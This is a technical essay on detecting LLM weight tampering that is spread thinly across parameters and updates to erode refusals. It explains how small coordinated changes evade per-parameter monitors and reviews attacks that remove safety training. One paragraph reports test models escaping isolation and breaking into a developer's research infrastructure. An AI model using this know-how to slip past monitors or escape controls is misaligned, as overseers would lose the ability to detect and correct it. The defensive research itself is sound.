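# Detecting Weight Tampering Spread Thinly Across a Model and Over Time

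## The attack and what a defender can observe

Gradual distributed tampering disables a large language model's safety training by making small changes to many of the model's weights over many updates. No single change looks unusual, but together they make the model answer requests it used to refuse. The problem matters to anyone who keeps updating a deployed model, whether the company that built it or a firm that adapts it for its own staff.

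### Weights, training and buried knowledge

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight or parameter, and the weights determine what the model does. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 124 million weights, while the largest current models have hundreds of billions or trillions. During training, the model attempts a task, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Ordinary training is therefore a long series of tiny changes to nearly all the weights, which is much of the reason that tampering through similar changes is hard to spot. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

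The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. Pre-training trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, producing a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training shapes how the model uses that knowledge. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected dataset, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the others. Safety behaviour, mainly refusing harmful requests and withholding dangerous knowledge, comes largely from post-training.

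Ordinary fine-tuning gives every weight a new value. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example at rank 8 on GPT-2, whose attention layers contain 768 by 768 matrices. The two thin matrices hold 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, which saves memory during training and space on disk. But adding their product to the original matrix changes practically every weight in it, so a small LoRA file does not mean that only a few weights changed.

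Safety training mostly suppresses a model's knowledge without removing it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training and that it is hard to remove afterwards. The low cost of undoing safety training is further evidence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of under $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists more cases, including one in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. These models are from 2023 and the prices are dated. But ten examples are too few to teach a model chemistry, so the fine-tuning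 must have uncovered knowledge the model already had.

This is why a tamperer may need to change the weights very little, unless the model never had the knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole scientific domains out of the pre-training data gives more durable safeguards. A tamperer would have to teach a model trained this way what is missing, which would presumably take a larger weight change.

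### Small, scattered and slow

To state the attack exactly, let θ₀ be the reference copy: a checkpoint whose safety behaviour someone has examined and approved, and which stays fixed for comparison. Updates δ₁, δ₂, … δₜ follow. After t of them the weights are θₜ, and the total weight change is

θₜ − θ₀ = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₜ.

In gradual distributed tampering, part of this sum is deliberate and harmful. That part is small per parameter, so no single weight moves further in any update than normal training might move it. It is also spread across many parameter clusters (groups of weights that the defender monitors together, such as one layer or one matrix) and across many updates, so no single update contains much of it. If an attacker divides a change evenly over 32 layers and 200 updates, a monitor that inspects one layer in one update covers only one of 6,400 pieces.

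Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, measure a weight change in three ways: L₀ counts the altered weights, L∞ is the largest change to any one weight, and L₂ is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A sparse attack keeps L₀ low and makes large changes to a few critical weights. A continuous attack keeps L₂ or L∞ low and changes many weights. A structured attack changes whole channels or layers in a coordinated way. Gradual distributed tampering is closest to a continuous attack, but spread over time. A per-parameter threshold, which raises an alarm only if some single weight moves further than a set limit, limits only L∞. Duan and colleagues experiment on image classifiers, and their attacker wants to cause wrong predictions, not remove refusals.

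A single large edit is much easier to detect than many small ones spread across a model and over time. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) presents an audit for "abliteration", the removal of a model's refusal mechanism from its weights, that compares a suspect checkpoint with a trusted reference copy. Cruder edits are easier still to detect. In *AI Integrity*, a policy study of secret changes to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note that weights set to zero are easy to see, and that adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with the logged checkpoints. They therefore rank direct edits to weights as a lower-priority threat. That ranking seems right for the edits they name but too hasty for weight edits in general, because it relies on the edit causing a jump in error.

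A single harmful fine-tuning run is more similar to this attack. It shares two of the three features, since its changes are small and spread across the whole model, but it isn't slow. The whole effect happens between one checkpoint and the next, so testing refusals before and after would have a good chance of showing it.

The definition also requires intent, which measuring the weights cannot establish. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for how well safeguards survive modification, distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for an innocent purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. Both can leave the same trace in the weights. A monitor that cannot distinguish them is still useful, because a defender wants to know about either, but its alarm does not show that anyone acted maliciously.

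### Who could attempt it, and what the defender holds

Insiders have the easiest route to tampering with a model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, notes that they already have credentials and know the systems, so they don't need the elaborate intrusion an outsider does. It mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code, but the story rests on a Chinese news source cited by Reuters and has few details. Banerjee and Aarne worry about both executives, who can override security controls, and junior engineers, who work directly on training and attract less attention. In principle, the developer has all the records that could reveal an insider's tampering: the reference copy, every checkpoint and the training data. But the insider may be able to alter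 those records too.

The insider could be an AI model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists among its threats a model inside a developer that corrupts the data, code or automated evaluators for the next generation of models. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lacked the ability to carry out such an attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, in July 2026 models being tested at the company got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into its internal research infrastructure while trying to solve the test. This suggests that gaining access, at least, is no longer what would prevent such an attack.

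An outside intruder has to break in first. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to try, and Duan and colleagues list the places where stored weights are exposed: cloud storage, automated software delivery pipelines, and shared repositories. An intruder can also attack through the training data, which Banerjee and Aarne regard as the main route, and the training run itself then makes the harmful change. The defender has the same materials to examine as in an insider attack, but an outsider is less likely to have had access to all of them.

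The customer of a fine-tuning service uploads training examples but never handles the weights. The provider trains on the examples and hosts the result, so it can inspect the starting model, every checkpoint and all of the customer's data. Reading the data is not enough to catch an attack, however. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found on OpenAI's service that harmless-looking examples can introduce harmful behaviour.

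A defender can observe less when the attacker supplies the model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) considers a team that receives a fine-tuned model from a supplier who may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input (the trigger) sets off. The team has the base weights, the updated weights and a few sentences describing what the update should change, but it doesn't have the trigger or the supplier's poisoned data. It can fine-tune its own clean models for comparison.

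In shared training, many participants train on their own data, often on their own devices, and send their weight changes to a coordinator who combines them. The coordinator has the combined model after every round and can keep the submissions, but does not receive the training data. A hostile participant can push the model slightly in the same direction each round. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026), which looks for poisoning in the divergence between models, proves that if the malicious push persists, the expected total extra divergence grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof assumes a constant push and an independent draw of participants each round, so it does not closely describe a patient attacker in practice. It still suggests that the persistence the attack needs also causes evidence of it to accumulate.

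Some defenders have only query access. For example, a government office that buys access to a hosted model can only send it prompts and read the answers. Banerjee and Aarne consider such testing unlikely to uncover a backdoor, since the tester may never find the trigger. A general weakening of refusals is easier to detect, because the same forbidden questions, asked every month, would start to get different answers, though the buyer must have kept the earlier answers to compare.

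### Three situations

What a defender can do with these materials depends mostly on whether the weights are supposed to be changing.

Once a developer has approved a model and put it into service, its weights should stay identical until the next release. Any difference should raise an alarm, so spreading the change thinly doesn't help the attacker hide it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in service, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, with that of the approved copy. This check is reliable only if the approved copy has not itself been tampered with.

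At the other extreme are open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run in private. Nobody is monitoring the attacker's machine, so the attacker has no reason to be gradual. Casper and colleagues note that users can easily switch off external filters, that nobody can recall copies already in circulation, and that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model. Such modification is common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. A platform can audit what people upload, but the developer's best chance to act comes before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says worst-case assessment of open-weight models must include their behaviour under malicious fine-tuning.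 OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company did this in August 2025 with its own open model, gpt-oss, deliberately training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see how bad the result would be.

The hard case lies between these two, where tampering is hidden among authorised updates to the weights. A fingerprint doesn't help, because every legitimate update changes it. Banerjee and Aarne concede that verifying integrity during training is much harder for this reason, and that storing the full state at every step would strain storage. A change in the weights is not evidence of tampering by itself, so the defender needs something to compare it with. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, compares the suspect model with a clean one trained with the same recipe on clean data. At both model sizes in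 the study, the poisoned model's weights moved further than the clean model's, even though the two scored alike on standard tests. This is encouraging, but the defender has to know the recipe, and half of the poisoned model's training data was malicious, far more than a patient attacker would use in any one update.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* instead requires whoever trains the update to declare limits in advance on its total size, its rank or the number of weights it touches, and then to prove mathematically that the update stayed within them. In one of its test cases, an attacker declares 100 changed weights but alters 500, scattering the extra ones. The proof covers the size and form of a change but not its effect on the model, so a harmful change within the declared limits would pass.

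Both methods judge one update at a time. Over a long series, the clean updates accumulate too, so the defender must find a small, steady push within a large, legitimate change without knowing when the push began. Few studies test this directly. Duan and colleagues test small changes over many weights, but only in image models and in a single act of tampering. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* examines persistence over time, but for a constant push in shared training. *SilentCall* tests language models, but with only one fine-tuning run each. None of them gradually weakens a language model's refusals across many clusters and many authorised updates while a monitor tries to detect the tampering.

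## How small updates add up to lost safety behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, even without an attacker. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of three models during such fine-tuning and found that they drift steadily toward those of a model trained to be harmful. Each step adds a little to the drift, and in most of their runs the worst loss of safety came late in training.

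In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a leading model on a standard collection of instructions with no harmful examples, and the model became more willing to comply with harmful requests. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for finding and repairing such damage, notes that later teams reproduced the effect in several families of open-weight models and with LoRA. Much of the early work compared a model before and after fine-tuning, which shows that refusals weakened but not how the weights changed during training.

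### Drift toward a harmful model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues first built directions for measuring the drift. Starting from the original weights θ₀, they trained one copy of the model to prefer the safer answer in pairs of safer and less safe answers. They trained two other copies on 3,000 harmful examples each, from two public datasets. Subtracting θ₀ from the weights of each copy gives one safety direction and two danger directions. As a check, they added growing multiples of each direction to θ₀. Answers became safer along the safety direction and less safe along the danger directions.

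They then fine-tuned the original model on everyday instructions and answers, and after each step t they computed

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖,

where V is one of the directions and ‖V‖ its length. This is how far the weights have moved along V since the start. Steps that lean the same way add up, however small they are, while steps in opposite directions cancel.

In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, the weights moved further along both danger directions throughout training, while their movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or turned slightly negative. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. A separate model rated the safety of its answers, with higher scores for safer ones. While the weights moved a distance of about 6 along the danger directions, the score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell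 below 1. Training on 50,000 examples instead of 3,000 left the weights about 12 along one danger direction instead of about 8, with a score of −0.3 instead of 3.8.

This is a concern for anyone who relies only on testing answers, because early in the run such tests would have shown only a mild decline, even though the weights had already moved a long way. The pattern isn't universal, since Llama 3.1 lost safety more evenly on one of the two datasets.

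The name "danger direction" may be too specific, though. The danger copies were trained to imitate example answers, as in the harmless fine-tuning, while the safety copy was trained by a different method. Some of the drift may therefore be common to all imitation training, such as a habit of answering every question. If a monitor projects weight changes onto a danger direction, clean updates should also score above zero.

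### Which examples cause the drift

If drift does the damage, the examples that push hardest in the danger direction should be the riskiest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a score for each training example z. They compute the change that a single training step on z alone would make to each weight matrix m. They divide that change by its length, because otherwise examples with short answers get inflated scores. Then they project it onto the danger and safety directions for that matrix, take the difference, and add up the differences over all the matrices:

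score(z) = Σₘ [uₘ(z) · dₘ − uₘ(z) · sₘ].

Here uₘ(z) is the rescaled change, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions, each of length one. A high score means that training on the example would move the weights more toward the harmful copy than toward the safe one.

To test the score, they ranked a harmless dataset by it, drew five groups of 1,000 examples from the highest scores to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the rates were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%, from the highest-scoring group to the lowest. The rates fell in the predicted order in 10 of 12 settings. A model that judged only the text of each example got the order right in one of six settings. Scores computed on the 8-billion-weight model also ranked the data correctly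 for versions with 14 and 32 billion weights, so they reflect something about the examples, not just the quirks of one model.

The score depends on the weights at which it is computed. At weights where small changes have little effect on safety, it identified risky examples less well, and the attack success rate for the top group fell from 71% to 38%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could use such scores to choose damaging data. The main lesson for a defender is that reading the examples is a poor way to judge how they affect the weights.

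### Why the damage can arrive late

It is odd that unrelated training moves the weights in a harmful direction. If only 1,000 directions matter for safety in a model with 8 billion weights, a random update should be harmless, because only about one eight-millionth of its squared length would fall in those directions.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that real updates miss the sensitive directions only at first. Near the original weights, the loss of safety is approximately

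½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where Δθ is the total weight change and F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's answers on safety examples respond to movement in each direction. The loss therefore grows with the square of the movement along the sensitive directions. Training follows the slope of its own objective, and that slope changes as the weights move. Springer and colleagues prove that if it bends the path toward the sensitive directions, movement along them grows at least as fast as t². Squaring this gives a loss that grows with the fourth power of training time, so twice the training does sixteen times the damage.

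The proof covers only early training and assumes that the original model already behaves exactly as its developer wants. The experiments support parts of the theory. A few directions do dominate, and overlap with them mostly distinguished damaging datasets from safe ones when training changed all the weights, but not when it used LoRA. The experiments didn't measure the fourth-power growth. In the curves from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, safety collapses at an accelerating rate, as the theory predicts, but the drift is fastest at the start, when the theory predicts it should be slowest. This doesn't refute the theory, because the two teams measured movement along different directions.

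On either account, the damage from a steady push need not be proportional to its length. If a defender accepts each update because it reduces safety only slightly, the next one may reduce it much more.

### Learning to refuse less

Studies disagree on how much fine-tuning on ordinary data harms safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 52% even after fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found almost no damage from ordinary examples. After fine-tuning on them, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.13 on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The experiments used different training settings and measures, so neither result shows how much damage to expect in general.

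Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that the content of the data matters less than the change in behaviour it requires. Safety-trained models refuse some harmless questions because they resemble harmful ones. Teaching a model to answer these does no harm in itself, but the model may learn to refuse less in general, and so answer harmful questions too. They call this safety offset learning. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from the similar observation that harmless fine-tuning makes models more compliant overall.

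The effect appeared only when the model initially refused many of the training questions and could not fit the new answers by learning a narrow surface rule that left its other refusals unchanged. When both conditions held, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.82, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful answers, and an automatic content filter flagged none of the training data.

The model failed to refuse 11% of harmful prompts when a tenth of its 1,000 training examples were damaging, and 94% when all of them were. Most of the increase came after the damaging share passed 70%. A small share of damaging examples therefore did little in one run, but the study doesn't test whether small shares over many runs would add up to the same result. They may not, because in some of its other experiments, compliance with harmful requests rose early and then fell back as training continued.

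The damage was also hard to see in the weights. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the directions of weight changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the matrices they examined, the damaging update had a similarity of 0.62 to a harmless update trained on the same questions in their original wording, and only 0.30 and 0.14 to two openly harmful updates. The harmless update was almost as similar to the harmful pair, at 0.29 and 0.11. In the 5% of weights where the damaging and harmless updates differed most, the damaging update was closer to the harmful pair than the harmless one was, but the gaps were small (0.23 to 0.20 and 0.13 to 0.04). Finding that 5% also required the matching harmless update, which a monitor will rarely have.

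### Is safety behaviour concentrated or spread out?

If safety behaviour depends on a small part of the model, a monitor can watch that part closely, but an attacker who finds it can do damage with a smaller total change. The attacker has more places to hide a change when the behaviour depends on the whole model, and the monitor then has to combine evidence from all of them.

The best evidence for concentration comes from Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, presented at the ACL conference. They write S for the average safety of a model's answers to harmful prompts. For small changes,

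ΔS ≈ Σᵢ (∂S/∂θᵢ) Δθᵢ,

where the derivative is the sensitivity of safety to weight i and Δθᵢ is the change in that weight. The formula also shows how safety can collapse without a large change anywhere: if millions of tiny terms have the same sign, their sum can be large. To rank the weights, Qi and colleagues multiply each one's sensitivity by the typical spread of weights like it, as an estimate of how far it might move.

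In Llama 3 8B, adding random noise to the top-ranked 1% of weights raised the attack success rate on one benchmark from 15% to 59%, while adding it to a random 1% left the rate almost unchanged. Adding noise to just the top 0.1% raised the rate to 42%. In a model with 70 billion weights, noise on the top 1% raised it from 16% to 56%.

A second experiment instead added safety to models that had never had safety training. Updating only the top 1% of weights for 100 iterations cut attack success by more than half. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 72% to 20%, whereas updating a random 1% lowered it only to 61%. This shows that a short, narrow update can greatly change safety behaviour, but it does not directly show that the same method would remove it.

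Even when the critical weights are concentrated in one per cent of an 8-billion-weight model, there are still 80 million of them, which leaves plenty of room for a thin change. Many of them are in the middle layers of ordinary models, but in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their components, they shift toward the late layers. A list of critical weights made for one kind of model therefore can't be used to monitor another.

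*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) presents contrary evidence. It compares the main directions of weight change in useful, harmful and safety training, and finds that they overlap strongly, with no sign of a region that serves safety alone. The two findings are compatible, because a weight can be critical for safety and also do other work. But a monitor that tracks the critical weights will then detect many legitimate changes.

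Another experiment suggests that defenders would still benefit from limiting which weights can change. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to classify news articles, changing only the tenth of its weights that mattered least for safety. Attack success on one benchmark rose by less than one percentage point, compared with about ten points when they changed a random tenth. A provider could impose this restriction on honest customers. The experiment used only ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show whether the restriction would stop training aimed deliberately at refusals.

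Safety behaviour can also look concentrated in a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while reading and answering. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) recounts earlier work which found that refusal can depend on a single direction in these activations. Many weights contribute to that direction, so small changes to all of them could weaken it. The same paper describes models trained to be safer without any examples of refusals, and these models resisted attempts to remove the refusal direction. How concentrated safety behaviour is therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model to be safe.

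Some weights are much more sensitive to change than others, but these sensitive weights are numerous and affect more than safety. A monitor should probably total the changes across the model and count those to sensitive weights more heavily, rather than watch only the sensitive weights.

### How quickly suppressed behaviour returns

A patient attacker also benefits because it takes little training to bring back what safety training suppressed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. They used each method to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover it. The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. The method with the best overall rating reduced this to 26%,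 about what guessing would give, and tampering brought it back to 66%.

Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples undid every method that left the model generally useful. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. TAR mostly resisted, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble producing fluent text. These results come from one model, and the number of steps doesn't measure the size of the change, since a single step can move the weights a long way. Still, an attacker who can contribute to 200 updates has many more steps than it took to undo these methods.

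Refusals are just as fragile across a much wider range of models. *TamperBench* covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering method, the team tried 40 training configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Preliminary tests on larger models did not show them to be more resistant. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

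Harmless fine-tuning raised the scores too, though much less. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after harmless tampering and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The 0.35 overstates the effect of an ordinary customer's fine-tuning, because the team chose the configurations that did the most damage.

The most relevant test for gradual tampering used a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, but still brought Qwen3-8B's score to 0.56. A defence called Booster, applied beforehand and tuned against this attack, reduced the score to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, however, no version of either defence in that comparison kept the score below 0.82, so a defence can work against a weak attack and fail against a strong one. The test used only one weak attack, so it doesn't show the effect of a long series of them, which is what matters for gradual tampering.

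### What pacing might change

None of these experiments includes an attacker who adjusts the size or timing of changes to stay below a monitor's limit. The drift that Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured came from harmless training with no adversary, while the attackers in the recovery tests had no monitor to avoid and no reason to go slowly. The strong evidence that small changes accumulate and that safety behaviour is fragile therefore doesn't establish that an attack paced to avoid detection would work.

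Research on repeated fine-tuning is closer to the case of tampering spread over time. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that safety erosion compounds when a developer adapts a model to one field after another, and that the existing defences it surveys handle only a single task. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this erosion to the training examples that require the largest changes to the weights. Leaving those examples out preserved safety well in Qwen models but only modestly in Llama 3.1. Both studies assume honest developers, so neither shows what happens when someone deliberately chooses examples that this filter would miss.

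Spreading the harmful changes over time could make the attack harder. Legitimate updates between those changes might partly restore the refusals, especially if the developer repeats safety training, and the attacker would have to undo that recovery. But spreading them out could also make the attack easier, because ordinary updates erode safety too. The attacker would then need to cause only part of the drift, and the rest would show no signs of tampering because it came from legitimate updates.

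## Why limits on single parameters miss a joint change

Small weight changes can alter a model's behaviour a lot, even if no single weight moves far enough to exceed a per-parameter threshold. This happens when the changes all push the behaviour the same way, so that their effects add up over millions or billions of weights. If the changes are unrelated, their effects mostly cancel, and it is reasonable to infer that the model hasn't changed much because none of its weights has moved far.

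### How small changes add up

Let f be any number that describes the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it leans toward refusing a harmful request. For small weight changes,

Δf ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ Δθᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, the rate at which f changes as that weight moves. The formula for safety in the previous section is a special case.

Suppose a monitor lets each weight move by at most ε. No term in the sum can then be larger than ε|gᵢ|, and a term reaches that size when its weight moves the full distance. If every weight also moves in the direction that lowers f, the total effect is as large as it can be:

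ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|).

This total grows with the number of weights N, even though the limit on each weight stays the same.

Suppose a model has a million weights, each with a gradient of size 0.01, and no weight may move by more than 0.001. Each weight then contributes at most 0.00001 to the total change. If all the contributions have the same sign, they add up to 10. If each weight instead moves by 0.001 in a random direction, the total is typically about 0.01, because a sum of N random signs is usually about √N. The coordinated change therefore has about 1,000 times the effect of the random one, but a per-parameter monitor would give the same reading for both.

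Suppose f is the log-odds of refusing, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of refusing to the chance of complying. A model that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests has log-odds of about 6.9. Lowering this by 0.01 makes no visible difference, while lowering it by 10 cuts the refusal rate to about 4%. The formula wouldn't be accurate over such a large change, but it shows the difference in scale.

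Tightening the limit doesn't solve the problem. To keep the worst case down to 0.01, the monitor would have to stop any weight from moving by more than one millionth, and ordinary fine-tuning would exceed that limit almost at once.

The example exaggerates the gap, which is widest when every weight matters equally. If only 1% of the million weights affected f, the coordinated change would be 100 times as strong as the random one, not 1,000 times.

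In other respects the formula understates the problem. In the theory of Springer and colleagues, damage grows with the square of how far the weights move along sensitive directions. If there is one such direction and it involves a million weights equally, a coordinated change does a million times as much damage as a random change of the same size does on average.

*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) finds the worst case, without the linear approximation, for multi-layer networks whose units never output negative numbers. When each weight can move by a fixed amount, the total output is largest if every first-layer weight moves in the direction of its input's sign and every later weight increases. The worst case is again many small changes with coordinated signs, and their effects compound across layers.

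The same problem arose earlier in distributed learning. In 2019, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed that small changes to many parameters, within the normal spread of honest participants' updates, could defeat rules meant to combine updates safely when some participants are hostile.

### Why surviving random noise proves little

A developer might try to find a safe limit by adding random noise to the weights and checking whether the model still refuses. The results would be reassuring, but they would provide almost no evidence about the effect of coordinated changes.

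*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) tested four safety-trained models by moving their weights in a random direction. Each model stayed safe within a region around its original weights, but its safety dropped sharply outside that region. The paper calls this region a "safety basin" and finds that larger models have wider ones.

Qi and colleagues found that even adding noise to a random 5% of the weights raised the attack success rate only from 15.3% to 16.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 16.2% to 18.2% for Llama 3 70B.

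A model can tolerate random changes to its weights and still lose its safety behaviour easily through fine-tuning, because very little of a random change falls in any particular harmful direction. To move a model with N weights equally far in that direction, random noise typically has to be about √N times as long as a change made directly along it. For 8 billion weights, that is about 89,000 times as long.

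Fine-tuning isn't random, so it can follow the harmful directions. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved a model's weights along two directions. The model stayed safe over a wide range along the first, which was the difference between a safety-trained model and its counterpart without that training. The second came from fine-tuning on harmful data, and a much smaller movement along it made safety fall sharply. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* describes earlier work with a similar result, in which random changes within the basin left safety intact but fine-tuning moved the weights out of it. But the paper itself found that safety and usefulness share the same main directions, which is a reason to doubt that a defender will find one harmful direction separate from the useful ones.

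### Equal lengths, unequal effects

Limiting the total length of the change, instead of the movement of each weight, would take all the weights into account together, but two changes of the same length can affect behaviour very differently.

Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, demonstrated this on a classifier with 24 weights and 80 test inputs. Starting from the same weights, Nagaraj made one change along the gradient of the training loss and another of equal length at right angles to it. Nagaraj measured how much each change affected behaviour using the KL divergence between the classifier's answers before and after, which is zero if the answers stay the same.

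| Length of the change | KL divergence, at right angles to the gradient | KL divergence, along the gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0194 | 2.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.0764 | 0.1764 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.2114 | 0.4935 | 2.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.8371 | 2.0040 | 2.39 |

On average, the change along the gradient had 2.3 times the effect. Nagaraj warns that this ratio depends on the starting weights, the inputs and the directions, so it isn't an estimate for language models. Even in this classifier, the ratio could have been much larger, because some weight changes have no effect. For example, a change that adds the same amount to all of the classifier's output scores leaves its answers unchanged.

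The effect also grew roughly with the square of the length, so a change ten times as long produced about a hundred times the divergence. If a defender doubles the permitted length, the possible effect in any given direction roughly quadruples.

### Five tests on one change

We can use an idealised case to calculate how much it helps to combine evidence from many weights. In this case, a monitor watches a million weights, divided into 1,000 clusters of 1,000. It divides each weight's change by the standard deviation of that weight's changes in clean updates. In a clean update, the resulting numbers are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tampering adds 0.01 to every number, so it shifts each weight by a hundredth of its usual variation.

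Suppose that the defender sets each of five tests to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean updates.

| Test | How far tampering moves the result, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a single weight | 0.01 for each weight | 5.3% |
| Sum of squares over all weights | 0.07 | about 6% |
| Largest cluster mean | 0.32 for each cluster | about 16% |
| Sum of squared cluster scores | 2.2 | about 70% |
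| Projection onto the known harmful direction | 10 | almost 100% |

With a million weights, some will move a long way by chance, so the defender has to set the per-parameter limit at about 5.3 standard deviations to keep false alarms to 5%. A shift of 0.01 standard deviations hardly changes the chance that some weight will exceed that limit, so the monitor is almost as likely to raise an alarm on a clean update as on a tampered one.

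Averaging within clusters reduces the noise but keeps the shift. The mean of 1,000 independent numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so a shift of 0.01 is 0.32 standard deviations. But the defender now checks 1,000 clusters and needs a limit of about 3.9 standard deviations for each. The shift raises the chance that a given cluster exceeds this limit from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,600. With 1,000 clusters, at least one triggers an alarm 16% of the time.

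The two sums of squares show the value of averaging most clearly. Over individual weights, tampering adds 1,000,000 × 0.01², or 100, to the sum. The sum's normal standard deviation is √2,000,000, or about 1,414, so it rises by 0.07 standard deviations. For the second sum, the defender divides each cluster's mean by that mean's normal standard deviation to get a score, then adds the squares of the 1,000 scores. Tampering shifts each score by 0.32, so this sum also rises by 100. But its standard deviation is only √2,000, or about 45, so the rise is 2.2 standard deviations.

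Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, give the general rule that, with many scores, a sum-of-squares test succeeds when the total squared shift is large compared with the square root of the number of scores, and fails when it is small by comparison. Grouping weights whose changes have the same sign reduces the number of scores without changing the total squared shift.

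To compute the projection, the defender multiplies each weight's change by the matching entry of a unit vector in a harmful direction and adds up the results. In this example every entry is 1/1,000, so the shift is 1,000,000 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 10, while the noise still has a standard deviation of 1. The other tests use less knowledge about the attack and give much weaker results.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

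The 16% figure unrealistically assumes that every cluster shifts upward and that the defender looks only for upward shifts. A defender who knew that every shift was upward would not need clusters, because the plain mean of all the weights would move by 10 standard deviations. If some clusters shift up and others down, the defender has to look for both, and the cluster-mean test raises an alarm only about 10% of the time. The plain mean typically moves by only about 0.3 standard deviations, which makes it nearly useless. The sum of squared cluster scores still moves by 2.2 standard deviations, because squaring removes the signs.

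A more serious problem arises if the signs of the shifts differ within clusters. They usually will, because increasing some weights in a matrix makes refusal more likely and increasing others makes it less likely. With random signs, the shifts within each cluster mostly cancel, and the sum of squared cluster scores moves by only about 0.002 standard deviations. The projection still moves by 10, because it accounts for the sign of each weight's effect. A defender can keep the benefits of clustering by projecting each cluster's change onto the harmful direction before squaring and summing, but this again requires knowing that direction.

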